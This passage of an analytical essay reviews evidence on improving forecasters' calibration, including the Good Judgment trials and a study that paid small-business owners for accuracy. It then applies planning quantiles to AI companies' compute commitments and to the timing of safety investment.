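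Even so, 60% is well short of the intended 80%. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain 35% of outcomes has to make them about 2.8 times as wide, while one whose ranges contain 60% has to make them about 1.5 times as wide. Asking separate questions therefore corrects much of the overconfidence, and forecasters can use their own track records to correct the rest.

### The Good Judgment trials

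The best-known trials of forecasting training took place in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services. Five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, so a difference in scores between the groups is good evidence that training had an effect.

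*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to start from a reference class, average several estimates, extend trends carefully and watch for overconfidence. Another taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. The volunteers then gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could revise their answers until a question closed.

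*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results for all four years. It uses the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves its figures to match the 0-to-1 score used for Carol. The first year's figures are for the version of the training that taught reference classes. The other version did about as well.

| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Reported improvement |
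|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

A forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. If she could say 75% and be right 75% of the time, she would score 0.19, an improvement about as large as the one from training. That is a good improvement for less than an hour of training, and it lasted through each tournament of about nine months. Training made people better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

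Experience without training did not improve accuracy. In the second year, untrained volunteers who had already taken part for a year scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored slightly worse. People who revised their forecasts more frequently scored better, but that may have been only because they were more motivated or had more recent news to work from.

In the fourth year, trained volunteers ticked boxes for the principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained by reference classes scored best. This fits the case for the outside view, but the volunteers chose when to use a reference class and may have done so mainly on questions with an obvious one.

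#### How much of the gain was forecasting skill?

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two years and disputed the original conclusions. The volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone could score well by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly clear, without being a better forecaster. When Hauenstein and colleagues allowed for such differences, the apparent effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers sets out this objection in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, which outlines a project on the dispute.

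The original analysis partly accounted for forecasters choosing which questions to answer and when. Mellers and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores on the same question, and training still helped after they adjusted for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of revisions. Training probably did cause the better scores, because volunteers were assigned to it at random, but how it did so is disputed. If trained volunteers gained partly through their choice of questions or timing, a firm that needs a particular forecast on a particular day should expect a smaller gain.

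Timing had a large effect on accuracy. Among volunteers who worked alone in the first year, training improved the scores of forecasts made in a question's first week from 0.22 to 0.20. Untrained volunteers' forecasts in the last week scored 0.155, so news that arrived over a few months improved the forecasts about three times as much as training did. Someone who must commit money now for five years cannot wait for that news. In the second year, trained teams' first-week forecasts scored slightly worse than those of untrained teams, at 0.20 against 0.19.

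Teamwork generally helped more than training. Volunteers who shared news and criticised one another's reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone. The project also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, in their own teams, and they beat every other group the next year. The superforecasters revised their forecasts far more often than anyone else, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

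The project paid volunteers $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was a public ranking, so these trials cannot show how much paying for accuracy would have helped.

### Paying small firms for accurate sales forecasts

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) tested whether paying business owners for accuracy improves their forecasts. The researchers collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 US firms in ten survey rounds between 2019 and 2024. All the firms took payments through the same large financial company. Each owner predicted the firm's revenue through that company over the next three months, and the researchers checked the prediction against the company's records. An owner normally earned $25 for coming within 10% of the outcome. The median firm had revenue of $72,000 a year.

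Only 18% of forecasts came within 10% of the outcome, although owners who were asked in one round put their chance of this at 63% on average. Forecasts were too high by an average of 16%, measured as the difference between forecast and outcome divided by the average of the two. That is roughly equivalent to forecasting $118,000 in sales and selling $100,000. Owners also gave a lowest and a highest figure for their sales, and 39% of outcomes fell outside that range. Owners' answers implied about half the true variance. They would have won the prize slightly more often by forecasting the same sales as the previous quarter.

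Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomised trials. The table shows the effects in percentage points, next to what 53 researchers, mostly in economics, had predicted.

| What owners received | Change in average optimism | Change in share within 10% | Predicted change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to look up past sales first | −3.7 | +2.0 | +7.8 |
| A prize of $400 | −7.6 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
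| Practice on invented firms | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) | +10.9 |
| Scenario questions before the forecast | +2.2 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) | +9.3 |

The researchers expected the most from the two methods that had no measurable effect, and they also overestimated the other two.

#### Why prizes removed optimism but not error

A $400 prize cut average optimism by about three quarters. Owners who could win $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the forecast, while those offered nothing spent 50. Their forecasts were lower, but the average squared error hardly changed.

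Removing the average optimism from every forecast would have reduced the mean squared error by only about 3%, because owners' errors varied so much. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, a tenth gave forecasts that averaged at least 37% too low, and another tenth gave forecasts that averaged at least 51% too high. The prizes moved the whole distribution of forecasts down, much as a routine markdown would, so they made optimists more accurate and pessimists less accurate.

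Bloom and colleagues suggest that many owners partly know they are optimistic and keep the belief to motivate themselves, their staff or their investors. A prize for accuracy means that optimism can cost them money, and a prize of only $25 to $50 removed more than half the average optimism. This resembles the advice to separate a sales target from a forecast, since owners could evidently produce a more sober number when paid to.

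Reviewing past sales data had a different effect, making both very high and very low forecasts less extreme. The researchers asked half the owners to open their account page and report the last three months' revenue before making a forecast. This took about 45 seconds and, by reducing those extremes, lowered the mean squared error by about 14%. Outcomes were also slightly less likely to fall outside an owner's range. In prize money alone, owners earned perhaps $300 an hour after tax for the extra time. But those who had done it once showed no lasting improvement in the next survey, even though they could open the same page whenever they liked. The benefit of the prizes also disappeared by the next round.

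This working paper had not been peer reviewed, and the firms it covers are quite unlike an AI company. In a 2025 survey that Bloom and colleagues cite, 45% of US firms with at least 500 employees had professional forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten. OpenAI's finance staff presumably already look at last quarter's sales.

### Why the training trials disagree

The simplest explanation is that Good Judgment's volunteers received much more training than the owners. The volunteers completed a 45-minute course with questions to check their understanding, and could return to it during the year. The owners saw charts of up to ten invented firms, forecast each firm's next quarter and then saw a suggested answer. This exercise added only about 45 seconds to the average survey.

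Still, the owners' errors on the invented firms fell by almost half between the first chart and the last. The suggested answers gave half the weight to the latest quarter and a sixth to each of the three before it. The owners could easily have applied this rule to their own businesses, but the practice did not show them their own past sales, and they may have believed that they knew better than a formula. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also found that calibration was hard to carry from one task to another.

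People may also find it harder to be realistic about their own firm than about a politician such as Berlusconi. An owner has plans, private information and reasons to hope, much like the curriculum team in Kahneman's story.

Motivation is a more likely explanation than education, because 95% of the owners had at least some college education. Good Judgment's volunteers took about two hours of tests to enter, and Chang and colleagues counted only those who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the people they counted probably enjoyed forecasting. The volunteers could also see their scores and revise their forecasts, whereas the owners answered a survey about twice a year and learned months later whether they had won.

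The scenario trial was a weak test of whether thinking about extremes helps, because all the owners were asked for their lowest and highest likely sales. The treated owners answered before the main forecast instead of after. The trial's failure therefore doesn't contradict Soll and Klayman, who changed how people constructed the range.

No trial varied these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. An outside analyst who forecasts AI benchmarks is more like Good Judgment's volunteers, and a founder who forecasts her own start-up's revenue is more like the owners. For the founder, putting past figures into the forecasting form is safer than relying on a course.

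### Whether short-range skill carries over

Good Judgment's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never much longer than a year. The firms were paid for three-month forecasts. But most commitments to data centres or safety research depend on what happens over several years.

The firms' owners also forecast sales for the next 12 months, and their errors on the quarterly and annual forecasts had a correlation of 0.68. Owners who were too optimistic about the quarter therefore tended to be too optimistic about the year. This is limited evidence about longer periods, because the year includes the quarter and owners made both forecasts on the same day, which inflates the correlation.

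Studies of longer forecasts are rare. Luke Muehlhauser concluded in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy that the historical record was not enough to determine how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities. Philip Tetlock and three colleagues used better data in a 2023 paper, scoring experts' judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time for border changes.

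The result is mildly encouraging, since it shows that some knowledge remains useful for decades. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI. They also studied what experts knew and didn't test whether a course would have improved their forecasts.

In the comments on *Overconfident Pessimism*, a reader asked how anyone could know that practice on short-range questions improves long-range forecasts. The author knew of no study that had tested this but expected some benefit, since most people are so overconfident that learning to be less sure should help almost everywhere. That argument is plausible for the width of forecasters' ranges, but it gives no reason to think their central estimates will improve. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions did not correlate with people's beliefs about the largest long-range risks.

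A course can teach forecasters to look for a reference class before forecasting AI revenue in 2031, but a good one may not exist. The course also can't give them the quick feedback that weather forecasters learn from. Someone who makes her first five-year forecast today won't be scored on it until 2031, and she may have changed jobs by then.

### Choosing, averaging and recalibrating forecasters

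An organisation can also leave its forecasters untrained and make better use of what they produce.

One way to improve accuracy is to choose forecasters with good records. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events by 743 people and found that differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over two years. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, treat accuracy as a stable trait because people with good records tend to keep them. This method works only with enough short-range questions to separate skill from luck, and, as with training, its connection to long-range accuracy is doubtful.

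Averaging several people's forecasts reduces error without anyone having to know who is best. The gain depends on how far they make the same mistakes:

variance of the average's error = s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Here N is the number of forecasters, s is the standard deviation of each one's error and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose s is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If ρ is 0.2, averaging ten forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.26. If ρ is 0.6, averaging ten reduces it only to 0.40, and averaging a thousand only to 0.39. People who forecast AI tend to read the same charts and news, so ρ is probably high. This is why 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey could together still underestimate the AI companies' revenue by nearly half.

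#### Statistical recalibration

Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities by a rule fitted to past results. A common version uses log odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new log odds = a × stated log odds + b

The constant b moves all the probabilities up or down. An a below 1 pulls them toward 50%, and an a above 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. For Carol's practice test, an a of 0.45 and a b of zero turn 80% into 65% and 90% into 73%, close to the shares she got right. The rule can't correct a forecast of 100%, because its log odds are infinite, so Carol should stop giving them. When Good Judgment's volunteers gave an event a 100% chance early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time.

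Averages often need the opposite correction. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each put an event at 70%, using evidence the other lacks. Someone with both sets of evidence would put it at about 84%, but the average is still 70%. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that their best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average away from 50%. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. But if both analysts got their 70% from the same chart, the average should stay at 70%. The right value of a has to come from the group's own past forecasts.

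For forecasts of quantities, recalibrating means applying the shrunken correction for past errors. The firms' data allow a rough test of setting its constant k at 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated how strongly a firm's earlier errors predicted its next one, and the sum of their coefficients is the share of a steady past error that typically recurred.

| Past errors used | Share that recurred | Share that k = 3 implies |
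|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 52% | 57% |

The match is close, even though the number began as a working assumption. The recurring share lags slightly when older errors are included, which suggests giving recent errors more weight. Small firms' quarterly sales are very different from AI revenue in 2030, so k may differ there, but real forecasts now provide some support for a value near 3.

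This correction also handles the differences among owners that made the prizes fail, because it lowers an optimist's forecasts and raises a pessimist's. But it would not have made the owners good forecasters, since four past errors and the survey date explained only about 13% of the variation in the next error.

### Help from AI systems

In a 2024 test by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 people, participants who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. That is at least twice the improvement from Good Judgment's training, though the questions and scoring differed. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so an ordinary analyst might now gain more from using one. The best human forecasters still led AI systems on Metaculus in May 2026, although the gap in that summer's contest was not statistically significant.

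Forecasts made by AI systems need recalibration too. When Metaculus fitted a log-odds rule to such forecasts from two of its quarterly contests, their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, about the same as Carol's potential gain from her practice test.

Using AI may reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If ten analysts consult the same model, their errors become more alike, and the average of their forecasts may be little better than a single forecast. They can reduce this problem by writing down their own forecasts before they ask the model. It is uncertain whether AI assistance or training improves forecasts of five years or more, because the outcomes are not yet known.

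### A practical programme

Suppose an investment fund or a safety institute has eight people who forecast AI capabilities and revenue up to five years ahead. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) recommends finding a clear measure of whether someone's judgement is working and then working out how to improve it, instead of teaching people a list of biases. The eight should therefore begin with perhaps 30 questions that bear on the longer forecasts but fall due within a year, so that they can be scored before the five-year forecasts are due. They could forecast OpenAI's revenue run rate next June, or whether a named data centre will open on time.

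Each person then takes one or two practice tests of about 200 questions with feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that more practice tests would add little. Another hour of training on reference classes and trends is worth the time even if the true gain is half what the Good Judgment trials found.

The forecasting form matters at least as much as the course, because people forget good habits. It should always show the latest value and its history, since the owners who had benefited from looking at past sales did not keep looking at them. It should ask for the low end of the range on one page and the high end on another. Everyone should fill in the form alone, then meet to compare reasons, and may revise their answers afterwards. Someone outside the group can then average the results and apply whatever correction the forecasting record supports.

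Prizes should depend on the one-year questions, because a payment in 2031 will not influence anyone's effort today. A prize for coming within 10% does not reward a good range or reducing a huge error to a moderate one. Paying by Brier score is better for probabilities, because forecasters then do best by reporting what they believe. Small payments spread over many questions are also safer than one large prize for the winner, which would tempt people to gamble on extreme forecasts. People who receive a bonus for beating a forecast should not be the ones who make it.

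Training might improve such a group's Brier score on one-year yes-or-no questions from 0.20 to about 0.18, and averaging its members' forecasts might improve it further. The group's 80% ranges might contain 60% of outcomes instead of 35%, and close to 80% once it uses its track record to decide how much to widen them. For five-year forecasts, the main expected benefit is wider ranges. The central estimates may hardly change, and people who have to commit money will still need to choose a point in a wide range to plan on.

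## Choosing the number to plan on when money must be committed

A buyer should rarely plan on the forecaster's best estimate, because ordering too much and ordering too little seldom cost the same. If an unused unit costs three times as much as a missing one, the right order is the 25th percentile of forecast demand. The buyer should allow for caution when choosing the percentile and keep the forecast unbiased. For AI computing capacity, the costs of ordering too much and too little are so uncertain that the right percentile could be anywhere from the 25th to the 82nd.

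### The planning quantile

Suppose a company rents compute for $3 a unit, sells it for $4 and has to order before it knows demand. It loses $1 of profit on each unit of demand it can't meet (u, the cost of ordering too little) and wastes $3 of rent on each unused unit (o, the cost of ordering too much).

To find the best order, consider adding one unit to an order of q units. If demand is above q, the company sells the extra unit and gains u. Otherwise it wastes o. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is q or less. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

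u × (1 − F(q)) > o × F(q)

The company should keep adding units until the two sides are equal, which happens when

F(q) = u/(u + o)

The planning quantile is u/(u + o), where u is the cost of ordering one unit too few and o is the cost of ordering one unit too many. With u = 1 and o = 3 it is 1/4, so the company should order the 25th percentile of demand. The median is the right order only if the two costs are equal. If demand is lognormal with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the 25th percentile is 100 × e^(−0.674 × 0.5), or about 71.

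The table gives the expected cost of several orders, which is the lost profit plus the wasted rent, averaged over all levels of demand.

| Basis of the order | Units | True percentile | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 50th | $73 |
| 25th percentile | 71 | 25th | $59 |
| 25th percentile of a forecast already cut to 71 | 51 | 9th | $66 |
| 25th percentile of a forecast already cut to 51 | 36 | 2nd | $77 |

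In the third row, a finance director who worries about idle capacity has cut the forecast from 100 to 71. A planner who doesn't know this then takes the 25th percentile of the new forecast. The company therefore orders as if an unused unit cost ten times as much as a missing one, although the true ratio is three. In this example, two cuts are still better than none, but a third makes the result worse than planning on the median.

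A marked-down forecast also misleads people who lose more money by planning too low than too high. If the company loses $3 for each customer it lacks the staff to support, and $1 for each extra customer its idle staff could have supported, it should hire for the 75th percentile, which is 140. A hiring manager who started from the marked-down forecast of 71 would hire for only 100.

The amount to order also depends on the width of the forecast range. With a log standard deviation of 0.25, the 25th percentile is 84, and with 1.0 it is 51. If ordering too many units is more expensive than ordering too few, a forecaster whose ranges are too narrow will lead the company to order too much even when the median is right.

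The formula weights every wasted dollar equally, which is wrong if a large loss would bankrupt the company. The planner can add a second limit, such as the largest order the company would survive in all but the worst 2% of cases. Demand at the 2nd percentile is 36 units, which bring in $143. With no reserves, the company could pay for only 48 units from that revenue. To order 71 units within this limit, it needs reserves equal to about a third of its $214 rent.

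### How a forecast error could bankrupt a buyer

Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company had to decide early how much compute to have at the end of 2027. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying more compute, given how soon he expected extremely capable AI.

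Amodei said in February 2026 that if tenfold annual growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But he said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also fail if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

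Two of these errors are much larger than they sound. A year's delay would leave revenue at $100 billion, a tenth of the forecast, and fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion, a quarter of the forecast. Only the $800 billion case is a small error in the amount, and it ruins the company because the example spends all the forecast revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei imagines a company whose $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company forecasting $1 trillion would buy $667 billion of compute. Revenue of $800 billion would cover this and leave $133 billion for other costs, but revenue of $250 billion would still ruin the company.

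Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for full tenfold growth, and that things would have to go pretty badly for it to get into financial trouble. The compute claim is hard to reconcile with his statement in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, unless it increased its orders between the two statements.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed

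As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. These totals include both firm obligations and contracts that the companies may be able to leave. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed contracts by the small newsletter AIStockWire, separates the two types of commitment.

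| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable | $441.7 billion | None identified |
| Partly cancellable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Terms unknown or unclassified | About $12 billion | $688 billion |
| Total contracts counted | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $688 billion it could cancel. Some "non-cancellable" commitments can also be cancelled, because Anthropic can leave its largest cloud contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's own total is larger than AIStockWire's partly because it includes an estimated $451 billion for leases that had not yet begun, some of which the company can end. An earlier Reuters count, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, classed about 80% of $518 billion as firm. The resulting $414 billion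 is close to AIStockWire's figure.

Spending plans differ from contracts because OpenAI can revise a plan without a supplier's agreement. In July, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend $856 billion on compute, up from $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

The payments due each year matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, and it expected about $85 billion more from selling shares. So it could get through the year even if its revenue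 didn't grow.

Commitments look harder to cover in later years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. To keep that share, it would need revenue of about $178 billion a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow more. If its $750 billion in commitments fell evenly over 2027 to 2030, it would owe $188 billion a year, nearly four times its revenue run rate in November.

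Revenue can fall faster than these bills. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they can cut back at any time. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave a similar warning in April 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Quartz (2026). She told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Some board members also questioned Altman's efforts to acquire more compute. Three days after that report, Friar said in an interview that if anything was slowing OpenAI down, it was a lack of compute, not demand, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals* records. Both statements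 could be true, because a company can be short of capacity this year and still have ordered too much for 2028. But the account of her private warning relies on unnamed sources, and Friar had good reason to sound confident in public.

### The cost of buying too little

Anthropic made the mistake of ordering too little compute in early 2026. Demand exceeded its planned capacity that spring, and its prospectus describes this as a persistent problem. According to Tom's Hardware, the company fills such gaps with short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit.

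A more cautious plan would have made the shortage much worse. Before 2026 began, Amodei thought the year's revenue could be from $20 billion to $50 billion, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. If this was an 80% range, its 25th percentile was about $25 billion. Anthropic probably booked about $50 billion, so compute ordered for the 25th percentile would have served only half its customers' demand.

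A company that orders too little compute can look well managed at first. Amodei told Patel that AI companies buy compute in advance, so they make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it. Anthropic's results fit this. Compute cost only 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made an operating profit, and 58% in the third, when it made a loss. An investor who credits the profitable quarter to good planning may be rewarding a forecast that was too low.

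Some of the harm from a compute shortage appears only later. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. When demand is unexpectedly high, the company can move some of this capacity to paying customers, but its next model may be weaker. A surplus is also less wasteful, because researchers can use capacity that customers don't want.

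### Estimating the two costs for compute

Market prices give a rough idea of u and o. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculated that five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt when annualised.

Suppose a five-year contract for compute costs $15 million a year. A buyer who orders too little and rents short-term capacity for a year, while arranging a long contract, pays $25 million extra. If no short-term capacity is available, the buyer must turn customers away. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about $4.50 for every dollar it spent serving customers, after deducting that dollar, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, a buyer who is short $15 million of compute loses about $68 million. The cost of a surplus depends on how long the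 capacity stays idle.

| If the order is too small | If the order is too large | u ($m) | o ($m) | Planning quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent short-term for a year | Idle for five years | 25 | 75 | 25th percentile |
| Turn customers away for a year | Idle for five years | 68 | 75 | 47th percentile |
| Rent short-term for a year | Idle for one year | 25 | 15 | 63rd percentile |
| Turn customers away for a year | Idle for one year | 68 | 15 | 82nd percentile |

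These costs are approximate because the contracts cover different chips and the next customer may be less profitable than the average one. But the table shows that a buyer needs to know whether demand that falls short of the forecast would come later or never. If demand is only a year late, both kinds of shortage justify ordering more than the median. If it never comes, the buyer should order less, and may have to order even less than that to avoid bankruptcy.

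### Ways to commit less to one forecast

In a staged contract, the buyer orders a first batch and pays for the right to take more later. Suppose the company in the first example can reserve a unit for $0.30 and pays the $3 rent only if it takes the unit. Reserving is worthwhile if the chance of needing the unit is above 30%. A firm order is cheaper than a reservation if the chance of not needing the unit is below 10%, because at 10% the expected waste ($3 × 10%) equals the reservation fee. The company should therefore order 53 units firmly and reserve another 77, for a total of 130. Its expected cost, including fees, falls from $59 to $43. The supplier bears the risk of reserved units going unused, and would probably want a higher fee if many customers were likely to cancel together. Reservations stop being worthwhile if the fee rises above $0.75 a unit.

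Many of Anthropic's staged deals protect it if data centres open late, but not if they open on time and demand is weak. Nscale, a cloud provider, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end most of Anthropic's deal with another provider, Lambda, if Lambda doesn't secure the building in time. Amazon's loan facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon reaches delivery milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

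Cancellation rights protect against weak demand. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Cancelling would save about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost at full delivery. But SpaceXAI can also cancel, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

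This flexibility is expensive. Cape Fear Advisors cites an estimate by the bank HSBC of $22 million to $50 million per megawatt-year for SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google. Suppose a cancellable contract costs $30 million a year and a firm five-year one costs $15 million a year. A buyer that starts with the cancellable contract and switches to a firm one after a year pays $90 million over five years instead of $75 million, or $15 million more. If the buyer no longer needs the capacity after the first year, it pays $30 million instead of $75 million, saving $45 million. Starting with the cancellable contract is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of not needing the capacity after the first year is above 25%. This assumes that a firm contract will still be available at the same price a year later.

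If the contract allows resale, a company can reduce the cost of a surplus without the supplier's help. If the company in the first example could recover half its $3 rent, o would fall to $1.50 and the best order would rise from 71 units to 88. But an AI company is most likely to have spare compute when its rivals do too, so the resale price in a slump may be far below today's. The risk also depends on the type of chip. According to UA.News, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

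Broadcom, which supplies these chips to Anthropic, has taken on part of the resale risk. In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The guarantee could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, roughly the size of the senior loans, which Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts at $43.5 billion. The guarantee makes the loans safer, but it doesn't release Anthropic from its lease. Moody's, another ratings agency, warned that the risk to Broadcom would grow if it made several such deals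 in a short time.

OpenAI relies on a supplier's credit in a different way. Lenders offered better terms when Oracle, the software and cloud company, signed a data-centre lease than when OpenAI did, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. When Oracle signs, it has to pay the landlord even if OpenAI stops paying Oracle. In November, Oracle described its OpenAI contract as fully funded after raising $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build, but OpenAI may still be unable to pay Oracle.

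Contract terms can also depend on revenue, and some raise a company's costs when revenue falls short. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments to Broadcom by issuing convertible notes, a form of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that adds about $1.7 billion a year when the company is least able to pay it. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt. The notes postpone cash payments, but Anthropic's shareholders bear much of the cost if revenue disappoints.

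A trigger that protected the buyer would delay or shrink the next delivery if revenue fell below an agreed level. The supplier would bear more of the demand risk and charge for it. The contract would also have to specify whether revenue is gross or net, since OpenAI's gross and net figures for September 2026 were about $20 billion apart.

A buyer can also set such a trigger for itself by deciding in advance not to sign another contract until revenue reaches a given level. This requires no concession from the supplier, but the buyer may lose its place in the queue for chips and power.

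## Setting safety investment from uncertain forecasts

A safety budget depends on forecasts of both capabilities and revenue, because the arrival date of a dangerous capability determines when protection has to be ready, and revenue determines how much an AI company can spend on it. If each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early, the company should aim to be ready by a date with only a 10% chance that the capability arrives first, which can be many years before the median forecast arrival date.

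### Why caution points in opposite directions

Finance departments often prepare a single "conservative case" in which customers sign up late, models improve less than hoped and revenue is low. This is a prudent basis for borrowing, but planning safety work around it is reckless because it assumes that dangerous capabilities are far off. A company needs one case with low revenue and another in which dangerous capabilities arrive early, and its safety programme has to work in both.

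Suppose a laboratory expects revenue of $50 billion next year, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. It has a one in ten chance of earning less than about $26 billion. A safety programme costing $2 billion would take 4% of the expected revenue but nearly 8% of the low figure. If the laboratory fixed the budget at 4% of revenue, a bad year would cut the programme to about $1 billion, even though the danger might be just as near. To protect the programme, the laboratory could set aside the other $1 billion in advance.

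Fast progress in AI usually brings in customers, so early danger and low revenue coincide less often than they would by chance. But one company's sales can stall while the technology advances quickly, as OpenAI's did in October and November 2026. A company that is losing customers to a rival may have the least to spend on safety when the danger is closest.

### Preparing for an early date

Suppose a government wants defences against AI systems that can disable a power grid. Its forecasters give the waiting time for such systems, counted from January 2027, a lognormal distribution with a median of eight years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The government can choose a date with the same planning quantile used for computing orders. If a year of being late is nine times as bad as a year of being early, the defences should be ready by the date that has a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of the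 systems arriving before it. That date is 8 × e^(−1.28 × 0.8), or 2.9, years after January 2027, which is late 2029 instead of the median date of 2035.

| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Chance of arrival before the planned date | Time to get ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.7 years |
| 9 | 10% | 2.9 years |
| 30 | 3% | 1.8 years |

If the true ratio is nine, the expected cost is 19.7 times that of one early year when planning for the median, and 9.0 times when planning for the 10% date. Nobody has measured the ratio for a real capability, but the table shows that a rough guess is good enough, because raising the ratio tenfold, from 3 to 30, brings the planning date forward by less than three years.

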